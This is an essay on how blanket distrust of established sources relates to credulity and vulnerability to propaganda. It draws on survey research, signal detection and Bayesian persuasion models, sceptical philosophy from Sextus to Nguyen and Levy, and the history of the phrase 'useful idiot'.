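# Blanket Distrust, Credulity and Propaganda: Why Rejecting Accepted Beliefs Can Make a Person Easier to Manipulate

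## What blanket distrust, credulity and "useful idiot" mean

Blanket distrust is the habit of treating accepted beliefs and established sources as unreliable in general, without judging each case. Credulity is a readiness to accept claims without enough regard to how reliable they are. Several writers, including the historian Marc Bloch and the political theorist Hannah Arendt, have argued that blanket distrust can make a person easier to manipulate, although people who adopt it usually think it protects them from official lies. Arendt saw gullibility and cynicism side by side in the audiences of totalitarian movements.

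A person can reject every newspaper, ministry and university and still repeat a propagandist's writing almost word for word. Harford (2021) gives an extreme example in *What conspiracy theorists don’t believe is more important than what they do*. In March 2021, some followers of the QAnon conspiracy movement thought Donald Trump was still president. To believe this, they first had to doubt news outlets across the political spectrum, as well as the experts, the courts and the military.

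Belief may also come before doubt, though. Harford describes an experiment in which the psychologists Kari Edwards and Edward Smith had people read short arguments on topics such as the death penalty and then come up with their own arguments and counterarguments. Preconceptions skewed people's attacks on positions they disliked more than their treatment of positions they favoured. So a person may settle on a belief and then produce whatever doubt it requires. From outside, this would look much like blanket distrust, but it is closer to selective doubt.

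### Doubt, distrust and cynicism

A reader who thinks the latest unemployment figure looks wrong, but still relies on the statistics office for everything else, doubts one claim. A reader who expects the office to fudge its figures because it has done so before distrusts one source, which may be entirely reasonable. Blanket distrust doesn't require such a record. The reader discounts the office because it is official, along with the university and the evening news, before looking at anything they publish. Cynicism concerns motives. A cynic expects the people behind an institution to lie or serve themselves, whereas a milder critic would expect honest mistakes.

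Researchers often fail to distinguish these attitudes, partly because few of them define distrust. *Distrust within protected area and natural resource management*, the protocol for a literature review, lists several competing definitions. It quotes Lewicki and colleagues, who define distrust as "confident negative expectations regarding another's conduct". The Oxford English Dictionary defines it much more weakly, so that having doubts is enough.

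Low trust in a poll is poor evidence of blanket distrust, because many people who rarely trust the government do not expect it to do wrong. Cook and Gronke (2004), in *The Skeptical American*, asked the same people two kinds of question in a national telephone survey in spring 2002. On the standard question, 54% trusted the government to do what is right "only some of the time" or "almost never". The second question used a scale from zero (a strong expectation that government will do the wrong thing) to ten (a strong expectation that it will do the right thing), with five for neither. Only 23% placed themselves below five, and another 28% chose five exactly. The least trusting group on the standard question ranged from active distrust to the neutral midpoint, so it included both cynics, who expect wrongdoing, and sceptics, who withhold judgement. This was one survey, taken six months after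 the attacks of September 11, but trust on the standard measure had by then fallen back to about its earlier level.

Research on news audiences also separates scepticism from cynicism. In *Constructive Skepticism, Dysfunctional Cynicism?*, Quiring, Ziegele and colleagues (2021) find that the two attitudes relate differently to general trust in the media. According to *Media cynicism, media skepticism and automatic media trust* (2025), cynics and people who trust the media automatically both judge the media by partisan reasoning, while sceptics' judgements were independent of their political ideology. Sceptics also followed more news from a wider range of sources. If that holds up, cynics reach their judgements of the media more like uncritical believers than like sceptics.

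Another way to distinguish cynicism, credulity and scepticism is by accuracy, as the political scientist Pippa Norris does in a 2022 lecture summarised in *In Praise of Skepticism*, from the World Association for Public Opinion Research. Cynics underestimate how well an institution performs, the credulous overestimate it, and sceptics' predictions roughly match its record. By this definition, distrusting a corrupt ministry is not an error, and a person can't be called cynical without first finding out how the institution behaves.

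Psychologists also measure mistrust and credulity as personal traits. *Utilization of Mental Health Provision, Epistemic Stance and Comorbid Psychopathology*, a German study of post-traumatic stress, used a 12-item questionnaire with separate scales for trust, mistrust and credulity. People who score high on mistrust tend to see information sources as unreliable and to resist influence. People who score high on credulity are unsure of their own position, which may leave them open to misinformation and exploitation. The same person can score high on both. This meaning of credulity differs a bit from the everyday one, because a very confident person who believes nonsense might not score high.

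### Propaganda, disinformation and manipulation

Propaganda is organised communication meant to move an audience toward the sender's ends, and it can use true statements as well as false ones. Harford's example of propaganda that uses a true statement is the "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which American tobacco companies published in 1954. In it, the companies told smokers that scientists had publicly questioned the new findings about cigarettes and disease. This was true, because scientists routinely question new findings.

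Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads on purpose. "Misinformation" is a looser word, and experts disagree on its definition. *The Phase Model of Misinformation Interventions* (2025) reports a survey by Altay and colleagues of 150 researchers in the field, in which 43% defined misinformation as false and misleading information, while 30% added that the spreader must not intend to mislead. Manipulation is influence that gets round a person's judgement, for instance by hiding who is speaking or by playing on fear, whether or not the statements are false.

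The tobacco companies' campaign could work if smokers merely doubted the evidence of harm, even if they did not believe that cigarettes were safe. Harford adds the case of Darrell Huff, whose *How to Lie With Statistics* (1954) taught a huge readership to be wary of numbers. Huff later testified at a Senate hearing that the link between smoking and cancer was as spurious as the link between storks and babies, and a tobacco lobby group paid for an unpublished sequel about smoking statistics. Someone who already dismissed all official statistics would have served the industry's purpose without being credulous. Being useful to a propagandist is therefore different from being credulous, and evidence of one is not automatically evidence of the other.

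### Where "useful idiot" comes from

"Useful idiot" is a pejorative for someone who serves another party's cause without understanding that they do. The earliest use given in Word Histories' *‘useful idiot’* (2021) is from the British periodical *Saturday Review* of 11 June 1864. Émile Ollivier, a French opposition deputy, had voted for a government bill on workers' associations, and his allies called him a traitor. An elector then wrote that he could not support anyone who had voted with the government "on any conceivable occasion", which gave Ollivier the pretext he wanted for a public letter defending himself. Nobody had manipulated the elector, so the sense is not the modern one. The case is still relevant because, by rejecting everything the government did on principle, the elector helped the politician he meant to punish.

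The political sense of "useful idiot" dates from the 1940s. In October 1946 Bogdan Raditsa, a Croatian journalist who had escaped from Yugoslavia, wrote in *Reader's Digest* that the communists there had a phrase for democrats who worked with them, which he translated as "Useful Innocents". In April 1948 the *San Francisco Examiner* quoted Italy's interior minister, Mario Scelba, calling the Socialist leader Pietro Nenni the "No. 1 useful idiot" of the Communists. The *New York Times* used the phrase on 21 June 1948 in a report by Arnaldo Cortesi, who took it from *L'Umanità*, the paper of a rival socialist party.

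Baker (2014) wrote in *USEFUL IDIOTS*, a post to an American Dialect Society mailing list, that the paper was presumably hostile to the Communists, yet by 1951 the newspaper *Pacific Stars & Stripes* was presenting the phrase as the Communists' own. A book that apparently dates from the same year credits Lenin, who had died in 1924, but no evidence supports that. Popik's *Useful Idiot* quotes a Library of Congress librarian who in 1987 could not find the phrase in Lenin's published works, and the *Yale Book of Quotations*, which concludes that it "seems to be a myth". Popik also lists a passage in the *Congressional Record* that credits Stalin. Google Books dates the passage to 1936, but Popik marks that date as dubious.

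The term has also often been used simply as an insult. When Scelba, a Christian Democrat, applied it to his opponent Nenni before an election, Nenni knew perfectly well who his allies were. In 1946 a Vermont newspaper warned a local columnist that he might become a "Useful Innocent" after he had called for equal pay for equal work. Applying the term fairly requires showing that a person's conduct advances someone else's cause and that the person does not see this. Most uses skip the second step. Even when the label fits, it has no bearing on whether what the person says is true.

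People can end up in this position by different routes. Raditsa was a sincere believer. He wanted democracy, thought his communist partners wanted it too, and wrote afterwards, "I was one of those Innocents." An unwitting carrier may have no cause at all. She passes on a forged letter because it is interesting and has no idea who forged it. Others are paid without knowing the payer, such as a columnist who takes fees from a research institute and never learns that a foreign intelligence service funds it. She may be expressing the same opinions she would have expressed anyway, with the money only increasing how much she publishes.

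Raditsa's mistake was trusting his partners too much, so his story doesn't support the idea that distrust makes people useful idiots. If there is a connection, it probably lies in how people learn the truth. Raditsa learned it by watching it happen, but the carrier and the columnist would mostly have to learn it from a newspaper, a court or a government, and a blanket distruster already rejects those sources.

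### Discernment and threshold

Psychologists use signal detection theory, a way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, to separate two things that "being fooled" mixes up. Discernment is how well a person tells true claims from false ones. The threshold is how convincing a claim must seem before the person accepts it, whatever their discernment. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, compute both from the share of true headlines a person accepts (H) and the share of false ones (F):

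d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes about 0.84. A higher d′ means better discernment, and a higher c means a stricter threshold.

Suppose a reader accepts 80 of 100 true headlines and 40 of 100 false ones, then becomes more distrustful and accepts 60 and 20. The reader now believes half as many falsehoods but is no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Sensitivity (d′) is about 1.1 both times, and only the response criterion (c) has changed, from −0.29 to +0.29. The reader judges 140 of the 200 headlines correctly both before and after the change, because believing 20 fewer false headlines is offset by rejecting 20 more true ones. Where true headlines are common, the same change lowers accuracy. With 900 true headlines and 100 false ones, the number judged correctly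 falls from 780 to 620.

Now let the reader be strict with official sources and lax with outsiders, with the same discernment throughout.

| Reader | True accepted (of 100) | False accepted (of 100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting, all sources | 80 | 40 | 1.1 | −0.29 |
| Distrustful, all sources | 60 | 20 | 1.1 | +0.29 |
| Uneven, official sources | 60 | 20 | 1.1 | +0.29 |
| Uneven, outsiders | 91 | 60 | 1.1 | −0.80 |

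The reader now believes 60% of outsiders' falsehoods, up from 40%. If each side supplies the same number of headlines, the reader believes no more falsehoods in total than the trusting reader did. If outsiders supply three-quarters of the falsehoods, the total is a quarter higher. Anyone who pooled the two kinds of source would also calculate a d′ of about 0.95 and wrongly conclude that the reader had become worse at telling true from false.

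Real readers look only partly like this. Hubeny and colleagues had 274 Americans judge 80 political headlines, and on average they accepted 46% of the true ones and 28% of the false. Their thresholds were laxer for headlines that suited their party, by 0.66 on the c scale, and the gap was 0.90 in a second study on COVID-19 vaccines. The uneven reader's gap is about 1.1, but the participants' gap depended on a headline's slant, not its source. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled experiments with 194,438 participants in 40 countries and found that people on the whole tell true news from false and err toward scepticism. The extra scepticism fell on news uncongenial to the participant's politics, and congenial news met neither excess doubt nor gullibility. The strict half of the uneven pattern therefore has good support, but there is less for the lax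 half, which is the one that would make a person credulous.

### Two versions of the claim

The strong version of the claim is that any distrust raises credulity. This cannot follow from the meaning of the words, because, as the table shows, a uniformly distrustful reader accepts fewer falsehoods. The strong version could be true only if distrust had a psychological effect that damaged discernment itself, and such an effect may exist. Hubeny and colleagues found lower discernment (d′) in both studies among people high in conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to attribute events to secret plots by powerful groups, but this correlation doesn't show which came first.

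The narrow version of the claim is that distrust raises credulity when it is general, covering established sources as a class, and uneven, not applied to outsiders. If "uneven" just means "lax with outsiders", this is true by definition. We need evidence on whether people who reject established sources tend to become lax with outsiders or are just as strict with everyone else.

People who distrust established sources could also become more exposed to manipulation without lowering their threshold for belief, by reading less of what those sources publish. *Two Forms of Media Distrust* (2026) combined a survey with the tracked web use of 739 people during the 2021 German federal election. People who were more cynical about the media saw less news, especially from established mainstream outlets, while people who were more sceptical saw more. The narrow version predicts this kind of pattern, but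 it would also appear if people first disliked the mainstream outlets' politics and then became cynical about the outlets.

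## Philosophical arguments that nobody can doubt everything at once

A reader who was equally strict with every source would believe fewer falsehoods, so the case against blanket distrust depends on people failing to be strict all round. Philosophers have offered a reason why they would fail. Someone who stops believing the usual sources still has to act, and has to get the beliefs to act on from somewhere. The argument goes like this:

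1. Nobody can check more than a small part of what they rely on.
2. So a person who rejects the accepted sources has to rely on something else for whatever they cannot check.
3. The replacement gets in on weaker grounds, such as a speaker's charisma, an enemy in common or the feeling of having seen through something.
4. A manipulator can supply all of those.

Nobody can check much for themselves, so a person who distrusts a source needs a replacement, but only if they must act on the matter and cannot go on using that source. Whether people accept replacements on weaker grounds is an empirical question, and so is whether manipulators can supply those grounds more easily than honest people can.

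A parent who no longer trusts the health service still has to decide whether her child gets a measles vaccine. She can't run a clinical trial, but she can ask a neighbour or listen to a podcast. If she declines to form a view, her child goes without the vaccine, just as if she had decided it was useless.

The classic texts on doubt mostly ask whether a person could doubt everything. A blanket distruster does not go that far, since she doubts ministries and universities but believes her own eyes, her sister and the bus timetable. Even a perfect proof that universal doubt is impossible would therefore show only that she still has some beliefs, not whether they are good ones.

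### How little anyone can check

People rely on someone else's word even for their own date and place of birth, as the philosopher Neil Levy points out in *What should educators do about bad beliefs?* (2026). Scientists depend on each other in the same way within their own fields. Levy cites John Hardwig's 1985 example of a physics paper with ninety-nine authors. One subgroup had spent sixty person-years on its share, so the other authors had to take its results on trust. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, makes the same point about climatologists, who rely on statisticians, chemists and whoever wrote their analysis software.

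The Royal Society's motto, *Nullius in verba*, advises people to take nobody's word for anything. Levy thinks this is bad advice, because relying on testimony is reasonable as long as one watches for signs that a source is unreliable.

People who can't check a claim can sometimes still check its source indirectly. Nguyen trusts mechanical engineers because their machines work, and he trusts physicists because the engineers do. Such chains of trust can mislead, but people who reject a whole class of institutions lose these chains as well as the institutions' claims. A podcaster they turn to instead may have no such chain behind him. This seems to me the best general reason to expect people to accept replacement beliefs on weaker grounds, though it doesn't show that they do.

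### Sceptics who lived by custom

The ancient Pyrrhonists came closer than anyone else to doubting all sides equally. They opposed every argument with another that seemed equally strong, until they suspended judgement. The fullest surviving account is by Sextus Empiricus, who probably lived in the second or third century CE. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Sextus Empiricus*, the Pyrrhonists questioned whether belief is rational, while modern scepticism questions whether knowledge is possible.

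One objection is that a person who doubted everything could not get through the day. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, Sextus Empiricus answers that sceptics go by how things appear. They accept that honey appears sweet but decline to say whether it really is. They eat when hungry, follow the laws and customs of their country and practise the trades they have learned, living "in accord with the ordinary regimen of life" without believing any theory about it.

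Sextus has a reply even to an argument he cannot refute. He argues that every philosophical system rests on arguments that seemed unsound, or that nobody knew, before its founder was born. A good counter-argument may likewise exist that nobody has found yet, so one should withhold assent. Someone who applies this rule to every argument will be persuaded by neither a demagogue nor a physician, but someone who applies it to only one side can dismiss any evidence that side offers. Some Catholic controversialists after the Reformation used sceptical arguments in much this way to win converts.

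A consistent Pyrrhonist would be hard to recruit into a fringe movement because he falls back on what his neighbours already do, which is nearly the opposite of rejecting accepted views. But this can be dangerous in a badly governed country, where a man who follows the laws without asking whether they are good helps the people who make them.

René Descartes went further than Sextus in one respect, since he wanted to discard all his old opinions and readmit only those that survived examination. In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), he compares himself to a man rebuilding his house, who needs somewhere else to stay during the work. For Descartes, that temporary lodging was a provisional moral code, under which he would obey the laws and customs of his country, keep the religion of his childhood and otherwise follow the most moderate opinions of the most sensible people around him. He reasoned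 that if a moderate opinion turned out to be wrong, he would have strayed less far than if he had picked the wrong extreme.

Descartes's second maxim was to hold to a doubtful opinion, once he had adopted it, as firmly as if it were certain. He compared this to travellers lost in a forest, who should walk straight in one direction because they will at least get out of the middle. This is sensible in a forest, where nobody profits from where the travellers come out, but it would be very bad advice for someone whose first direction came from a manipulator.

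Descartes also warned most readers against copying him. He thought that hasty people with too much confidence in their own abilities would "lose themselves and continue to wander for life" if they left the beaten road, and that modest people did better to follow teachers who knew more than they did. He would have followed a teacher himself if he had had only one, but he had found that philosophers had defended every imaginable absurdity, and he could not pick out anyone whose opinions seemed worth preferring. His warning is an early version of the worry about blanket distrust, but he offers no evidence for it and does not discuss manipulators.

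### Doubt that leaves something alone

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce argued in "Some Consequences of Four Incapacities" (1868) that nobody can begin from complete doubt, and that people who claim to are pretending. People bring all their prejudices to any inquiry, and a rule to doubt everything cannot remove beliefs they have never thought to question. He thought philosophers should not pretend to doubt "what we do not doubt in our hearts", because they will only end up taking back the beliefs they claimed to give up. He accepted doubt that arises from a particular reason, which gives a person something specific to investigate.

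Some people claim beliefs in surveys that they don't hold. Levy and his colleagues asked 1,044 Australians about six conspiracy theories from earlier studies and one they had invented, in which the Canadian military was secretly engineering giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries. People who called the raccoon theory definitely or probably true endorsed an average of 4.08 of the other six, compared with 0.50 for everyone else. Of those who endorsed the raccoon theory, 56% also endorsed both the theory that coronavirus is a myth and the contradictory theory that governments are hiding that 5G networks spread it, compared with under 2% of the others. Levy concludes that many of these answers were insincere. Some respondents may just have ticked "true" for every theory, but those answers are also poor evidence of what they believe. Researchers who take such answers at face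 value will overestimate how often people who hold one wild belief also hold others.

Otto Neurath, a member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, denied that anyone could rebuild their beliefs from the ground up. In a 1913 essay on Descartes's lost travellers, he argued that thinking needs provisional rules as much as action does. He is better known for comparing people who revise their beliefs to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never put it into dry dock, an image he used again in the early 1930s. The sailors can replace any plank, but only while standing on others, so the image allows people to question any belief but not all of them at once. Someone who rejects every official source within a few months has not discarded all their beliefs at once, but may have very few left to rely on when judging what should replace those sources.

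Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *On Certainty*, notes from the last year and a half of his life, that doubt cannot start unless something is already settled. "The game of doubting itself presupposes certainty," he wrote. A historian who suspects that a letter is a forgery has to take for granted what its words meant and roughly how people made ink. Wittgenstein compared such settled beliefs to the hinges on which a door turns. A belief can serve as a hinge even if it is false. Someone who treats it as settled that officials always lie will not count an official denial as evidence against any claim.

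Most settled beliefs come from other people, and the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought that nature had arranged this. In his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) he described a "principle of credulity", an inborn disposition "to confide in the veracity of others" (quoted on the teaching page *T. Reid's argument*). He meant an inclination to believe what people say, which is milder than believing them regardless of their reliability. David Hume had held that people learn from experience to trust testimony. Reid answered that trust should then grow with experience, whereas children trust the most and become more cautious as they gain experience.

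In *Refining Reid's principle of credulity*, Antoni Diller argues that people start from a rule of accepting what others assert and learn when to override it, but don't all learn the same exceptions. Distrust could therefore become uneven. Someone who has learned to override the rule for officials and journalists may not have learned to do so for healers and podcasters, and will go on believing them by default. The mechanism is plausible, but the headline experiments that Pfänder and Altay pooled count against a strong default of believing news, because participants leaned towards disbelief.

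### Trust as a way of not asking

A person's attention also limits how much they can question. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen defines trusting a source on a subject as having an attitude of not questioning what it delivers on that subject. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept what the source delivers and to brush off questions about whether to accept it, though a strong enough reason can still make them question it.

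Nguyen describes distrust as active questioning, which uses up attention that people need for other things. He walks along a pavement without thinking about it, for example, but in a muddy field full of gopher holes he tests every step. After another driver hit his car head-on, he relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of them, but he could not stop worrying about what they would do.

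If Nguyen is right, blanket distrust takes a lot of effort. Someone who questions every forecast and every dosage will get tired, and may welcome a person who offers to do the questioning for them. Nguyen does not draw that conclusion, and it would need testing.

His account also allows people to rely on things they distrust. He quotes a trail-running manual that warns runners not to trust wooden bridges. The runners still cross them, slowly and holding on to something if they can. A patient can treat a hospital the same way, following its advice while asking for a second opinion and reading the leaflet. Because she still relies on the hospital, she doesn't need to replace it, and the argument about weaker replacements does not apply to her.

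### Who teaches the distrust

People may come to distrust one group and trust another at the same time. Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers, which people often confuse. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear from some relevant voices, and hearing from them fixes the problem. In an echo chamber, members have learned in advance to see outsiders as dishonest or malicious, so hearing from them changes nothing. His main example comes from Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, who studied the audience of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh. They concluded that Limbaugh's constant attacks on the mainstream media left his followers dependent on him and a small circle of approved sources.

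An echo chamber can gain strength from disagreement. Suppose a leader tells followers that outsiders will deny the group's beliefs. When the denial comes, the followers discount it because they expected it, and the leader's prediction has come true. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this evidential preemption. Nguyen gives the real example of Pizzagate, the theory that senior Democrats were running a child-trafficking ring from a Washington pizza restaurant. A believer went there with an assault rifle, found no captive children and surrendered to the police. Members of his online forum decided that he was a paid actor.

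Members also misjudge how many independent sources support a claim. They choose people who agree with them and then treat that agreement as independent support, which is a bit like buying several copies of one newspaper to confirm the headline. They make the opposite mistake with outsiders, attributing the separate findings of many climate scientists to a single hidden source. A person can make both mistakes while thinking hard and checking a lot.

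In Nguyen's account, however, the trusted voice often comes first. He imagines a teenager who grows up in an echo chamber and then investigates the outside world diligently, using the beliefs her family gave her to decide who is reliable. Her diligence makes things worse. Had she met the same evidence in a different order, she would probably have found her family's views absurd. She already trusted her family, who taught her whom to reject, so her blanket distrust results from manipulation, even if it later leads to more.

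The philosopher Quassim Cassam puts more of the blame on individuals. His fictional conspiracy theorist, Oliver, is gullible about conspiracy websites and cynical about the mainstream media, which Cassam attributes to bad intellectual character. Nguyen accepts that some people are like Oliver but argues that a careful person could end up with the same pattern of trust, so we cannot tell from the pattern alone how someone came to have it.

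The theory of echo chambers has limited evidence behind it. James Nelson and James Webster found that American liberals and conservatives visit the same media sites for similar amounts of time, and they took this as evidence against both bubbles and echo chambers. Nguyen replies that such data measure exposure, whereas echo chambers depend on trust. The reply is fair, but it means that evidence for an echo chamber has to include whom people believe, and Nguyen's own evidence relies heavily on one study of conservative American media. *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* also notes that researchers define "bubble" and "echo chamber" in such varied ways that their results sometimes cannot be compared.

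Nguyen's proposed escape resembles Descartes's method, but with trust in place of the demand for certainty. The person suspends all their beliefs, above all those about who is credible, and starts again by giving every source the same provisional trust. Nguyen admits that this is something of a fantasy, but he thinks Derek Black came close to it. Black grew up in a neo-Nazi family and became a young star of white nationalist radio. At college, where almost everyone else shunned Black, a Jewish student named Matthew Stevenson kept inviting Black to Shabbat dinners. Black slowly came to trust him, left the movement and spent years rebuilding a view of the world from sources the family had taught Black to despise. One case cannot show how often this works, but Black does not seem to have needed more doubt.

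### Reasonable people in a polluted environment

Levy is the most serious critic of the idea that people who reject accepted beliefs replace them on weaker grounds. He calls a belief bad when it contradicts overwhelming evidence and the believer is in an excellent position to know that it does. He argues that most people with such beliefs are trying to get things right, but that much of the information around them is bad. Climate sceptics, like everyone else, look for sources that seem competent and seem to wish them well, and they differ from their neighbours mainly in whom they end up trusting.

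Even so, Levy's account fits the claim about manipulators rather well. A speaker who attacks the people who have hurt you seems to be on your side, and a speaker who never hesitates seems to know the subject. Both signs are easy to fake, and Levy says that a good answer to a "gotcha" question is not a reliable sign of expertise. So the distruster in the original argument may be no more careless than anyone else, and may simply be relying on faked signs. If so, lessons in critical thinking would do little good, and Levy doubts that they do much.

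Levy has some evidence that conspiracy believers are not generally gullible. Gullible people should fall for scams repeatedly, but scam victims tend to stand out for their emotional vulnerability, which, as far as Levy can tell, is not associated with endorsing conspiracy theories. However, Hubeny and colleagues found that people high in conspiracy mentality were worse at telling true headlines from false ones, although everyone judged the same headlines. Levy could answer that the participants had different background beliefs, or priors, and that it is rational to judge a claim in light of one's priors. He grants that the issue is controversial and that researchers do not yet have a decisive way to tell biased reasoning from rational updating.

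Even if he is right, reasonable people are not safe. A person can reason perfectly well from what a trusted liar has told them.

### Judging conspiracy theories one at a time

Some philosophers think that automatically dismissing conspiracy theories is the greater danger. Charles Pigden has argued since the 1990s that a conspiracy theory is just a theory that explains events by a group's secret plan, and that history is full of such plans. The Watergate burglary and cover-up were a conspiracy, and so, on the standard account, were the September 11 attacks. Anyone who refused on principle to believe conspiracy theories would have to reject much well-documented history. M R. X. Dentith argues similarly that a conspiracy can be the best explanation of the evidence, and that only the evidence can settle whether it is. Even Nguyen, who thinks conspiracy theories are excellent tools for building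 echo chambers, agrees that some are true and that believing one is not a fault in itself.

Pigden and Dentith ask people to judge each case, and they object when others dismiss a whole type of theory without considering it, so their position is not blanket distrust. Their arguments don't support rejecting an official report merely because it is official. A follower might still use them that way. One could find out by asking what evidence would persuade that person that the official account was correct this time.

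A harder problem is that nobody can check most of what they rely on. Hardly anyone can weigh the evidence on how a skyscraper collapsed, so "judge it on the evidence" cannot mean that everyone should do their own research. Dentith answers that communities of inquirers should investigate conspiracy theories, with different people contributing different skills. That seems right, but an ordinary person must still decide which investigators to trust. The case-by-case view explains well what makes a theory credible, but it is less useful as advice to someone with little time to investigate.

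### Distrust with a record behind it

Some groups distrust institutions because of what those institutions did to them. Levy notes that distrust of official health advice is highest among the groups with the worst health outcomes, which have suffered harms from neglect to illegal experiments. In the best-known American case, the Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, from 1932 to 1972, and withheld penicillin from them long after it became the standard treatment. Levy also thinks that the people now running central American health authorities care more about scoring points than about health. Where that is true, distrusting an established source will make a person's beliefs more accurate.

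Distrust of this kind is based on a record, so it is not blanket distrust, although it can become that. Someone might have good reason to extend it from the Public Health Service to other agencies with the same staff or incentives. But extending it to every doctor in every country because they are all "official" goes beyond the record. There is no sharp line between reasonable and excessive distrust. Nguyen observes that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been wise to believe that most people around them were corrupt and untrustworthy, which might have felt much like being in an echo chamber.

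Being right about one source does not make a person better at judging the next. A patient with good reason to avoid the local hospital still has to decide whether to trust a herbalist, and her experience of the hospital does not help her judge him. The replacement may be better, however. In the early 1970s the Black Panther Party ran free clinics with volunteer doctors and nurses, and screened people for sickle-cell disease, which mainstream medicine had neglected. Those patients turned from an institution they distrusted to one that served them better. They could also see who worked there and ask neighbours about their visits, whereas most people cannot check a radio broadcaster in these ways.

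## Probability models of a reasoner without background beliefs

Someone who hears a claim they cannot check has to judge it partly by what they already believed, and Bayes's rule shows how much those earlier beliefs matter. The prior is the probability a person gives a claim before hearing new evidence for it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is simplest in odds, where a probability of 1% becomes 1 to 99 and 50% becomes 1 to 1:

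odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a website claims that a city is adding a sedative to its tap water, and publishes a leaked memo as proof. Such memos can be forged, so assume one is three times as likely to appear if the story is true as if it is false. A reader who knows roughly how waterworks operate gives the story a 1% probability before seeing the memo. The memo raises her odds from 1:99 to 3:99, or about 3%. Another reader has decided that everything he learned about waterworks came from untrustworthy institutions, so he discards it and starts at 50%. The same memo raises his odds from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%.

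The two readers weigh the memo equally well, so a course in evaluating documents would do nothing for the man at 75%. By moving from 1% to 50% before he read a word, he multiplied the odds by 99, which is more than four independent memos of this quality would have done. He is also easier to mislead about things that are true. If a claim deserves 99% and someone produces a misleading document with a likelihood ratio of 3 against it, the informed reader drops to 97%, while he drops from 50% to 25%.

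Then two more websites copy the memo. A reader who mistakes the three sites for independent sources multiplies the odds by 27, which raises the informed reader's estimate to 21% and that of the man who reset his prior to 96%. The copies should not change the odds, because the sites would have copied the memo whether or not it was genuine. Good background beliefs only slow this effect. Five sites mistaken for independent sources would raise even the informed reader's estimate to 71%.

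### What a sender can do by designing the evidence

A manipulator can often choose what evidence is produced. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much this power can help against a perfectly rational audience. In their example, a prosecutor and a judge both think that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides which investigation to run but must by law report the result honestly.

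The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of the time if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with a test that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge therefore thinks a flagged defendant is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, and convicts. She convicts 60 of the 100, even though she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor chose the test to get convictions.

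No other design does better. A rational person's beliefs after seeing evidence must average out to the belief they started with, since otherwise they would know in advance which way the evidence was going to move them. If the judge convicts only at 50% or above and her average is 30%, she can't be at 50% or above more than 60% of the time. So a sender can make a receiver act with a probability of at most

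prior ÷ threshold

or always, if the prior already reaches the threshold (50% for the judge). A receiver with a prior of 5% and a threshold of 50% acts at most 10% of the time. Raise the prior to 50% and the figure is 100%, and the sender need not supply any evidence, because the model settles ties in the sender's favour. If that receiver now raises the threshold to 90%, the figure falls to about 56%. Dropping one's priors is therefore quite different from demanding more proof, although people who do either may call themselves sceptics.

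These figures assume that the sender and the receiver share a prior. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study a sender and receiver with different priors, which is closer to a blanket distruster's situation. Suppose claims of some kind are true 5% of the time and the sender knows it. The sender's best test always supports a true claim, and supports a false one as often as the receiver's standards allow.

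| Reader's prior | Reader's threshold | Claims the reader accepts | Accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 90% | 5.6% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 90% | 15.6% | 32% |

A strict threshold for accepting claims undoes much of the damage from a careless prior. But the strict reader who started with a 50% prior thinks nine in ten of the claims he accepts are true, when only about one in three is.

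The judge, by contrast, loses nothing, because she gets 70 cases out of 100 right, as she would have by acquitting everybody. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms people in real life, limited rationality may be the reason. In another of their examples, a lobbyist who wants to influence a rational politician pays either for a fully revealing study or for none. Companies do pay for slanted studies, so perhaps their audience is not fully rational. But lobbyists may also be able to distort results afterwards, or have different incentives from those in the example.

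Demanding more proof can also leave a person less informed. *Memory Manipulation* (2026) analyses a sender who can either disclose evidence or manipulate the receiver. Disclosed evidence can shift a belief only by a limited amount, so the more proof the receiver demands, the less the sender gains by disclosing it. Above a certain level of demanded proof, every sender manipulates, including those with the strongest evidence, so the receiver learns nothing from the sender's choice.

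### Believing the opposite of the official view

Some distrustful people go further than ignoring officials and treat a denial as confirmation of the accusation. Under Bayes's rule, this is justified only if officials deny true accusations more often than false ones. If a ministry denies every accusation, its denials have a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change a reader's belief. If a fairly dishonest ministry denies 95% of false accusations and 60% of true ones, the ratio is 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, so a denial still counts slightly against the accusation.

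In a December 2007 blog post, "Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence", Eliezer Yudkowsky named the mistake of treating a claim as false because foolish people believe it. The summary in *Seq Rerun Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* gives the example that a fool who says the sun is shining does not make it dark. In a later essay, which Econlib (2011) quotes, he argues that the many embarrassing people who believe in flying saucers are no evidence against aliens, unless aliens would suppress flying-saucer cults.

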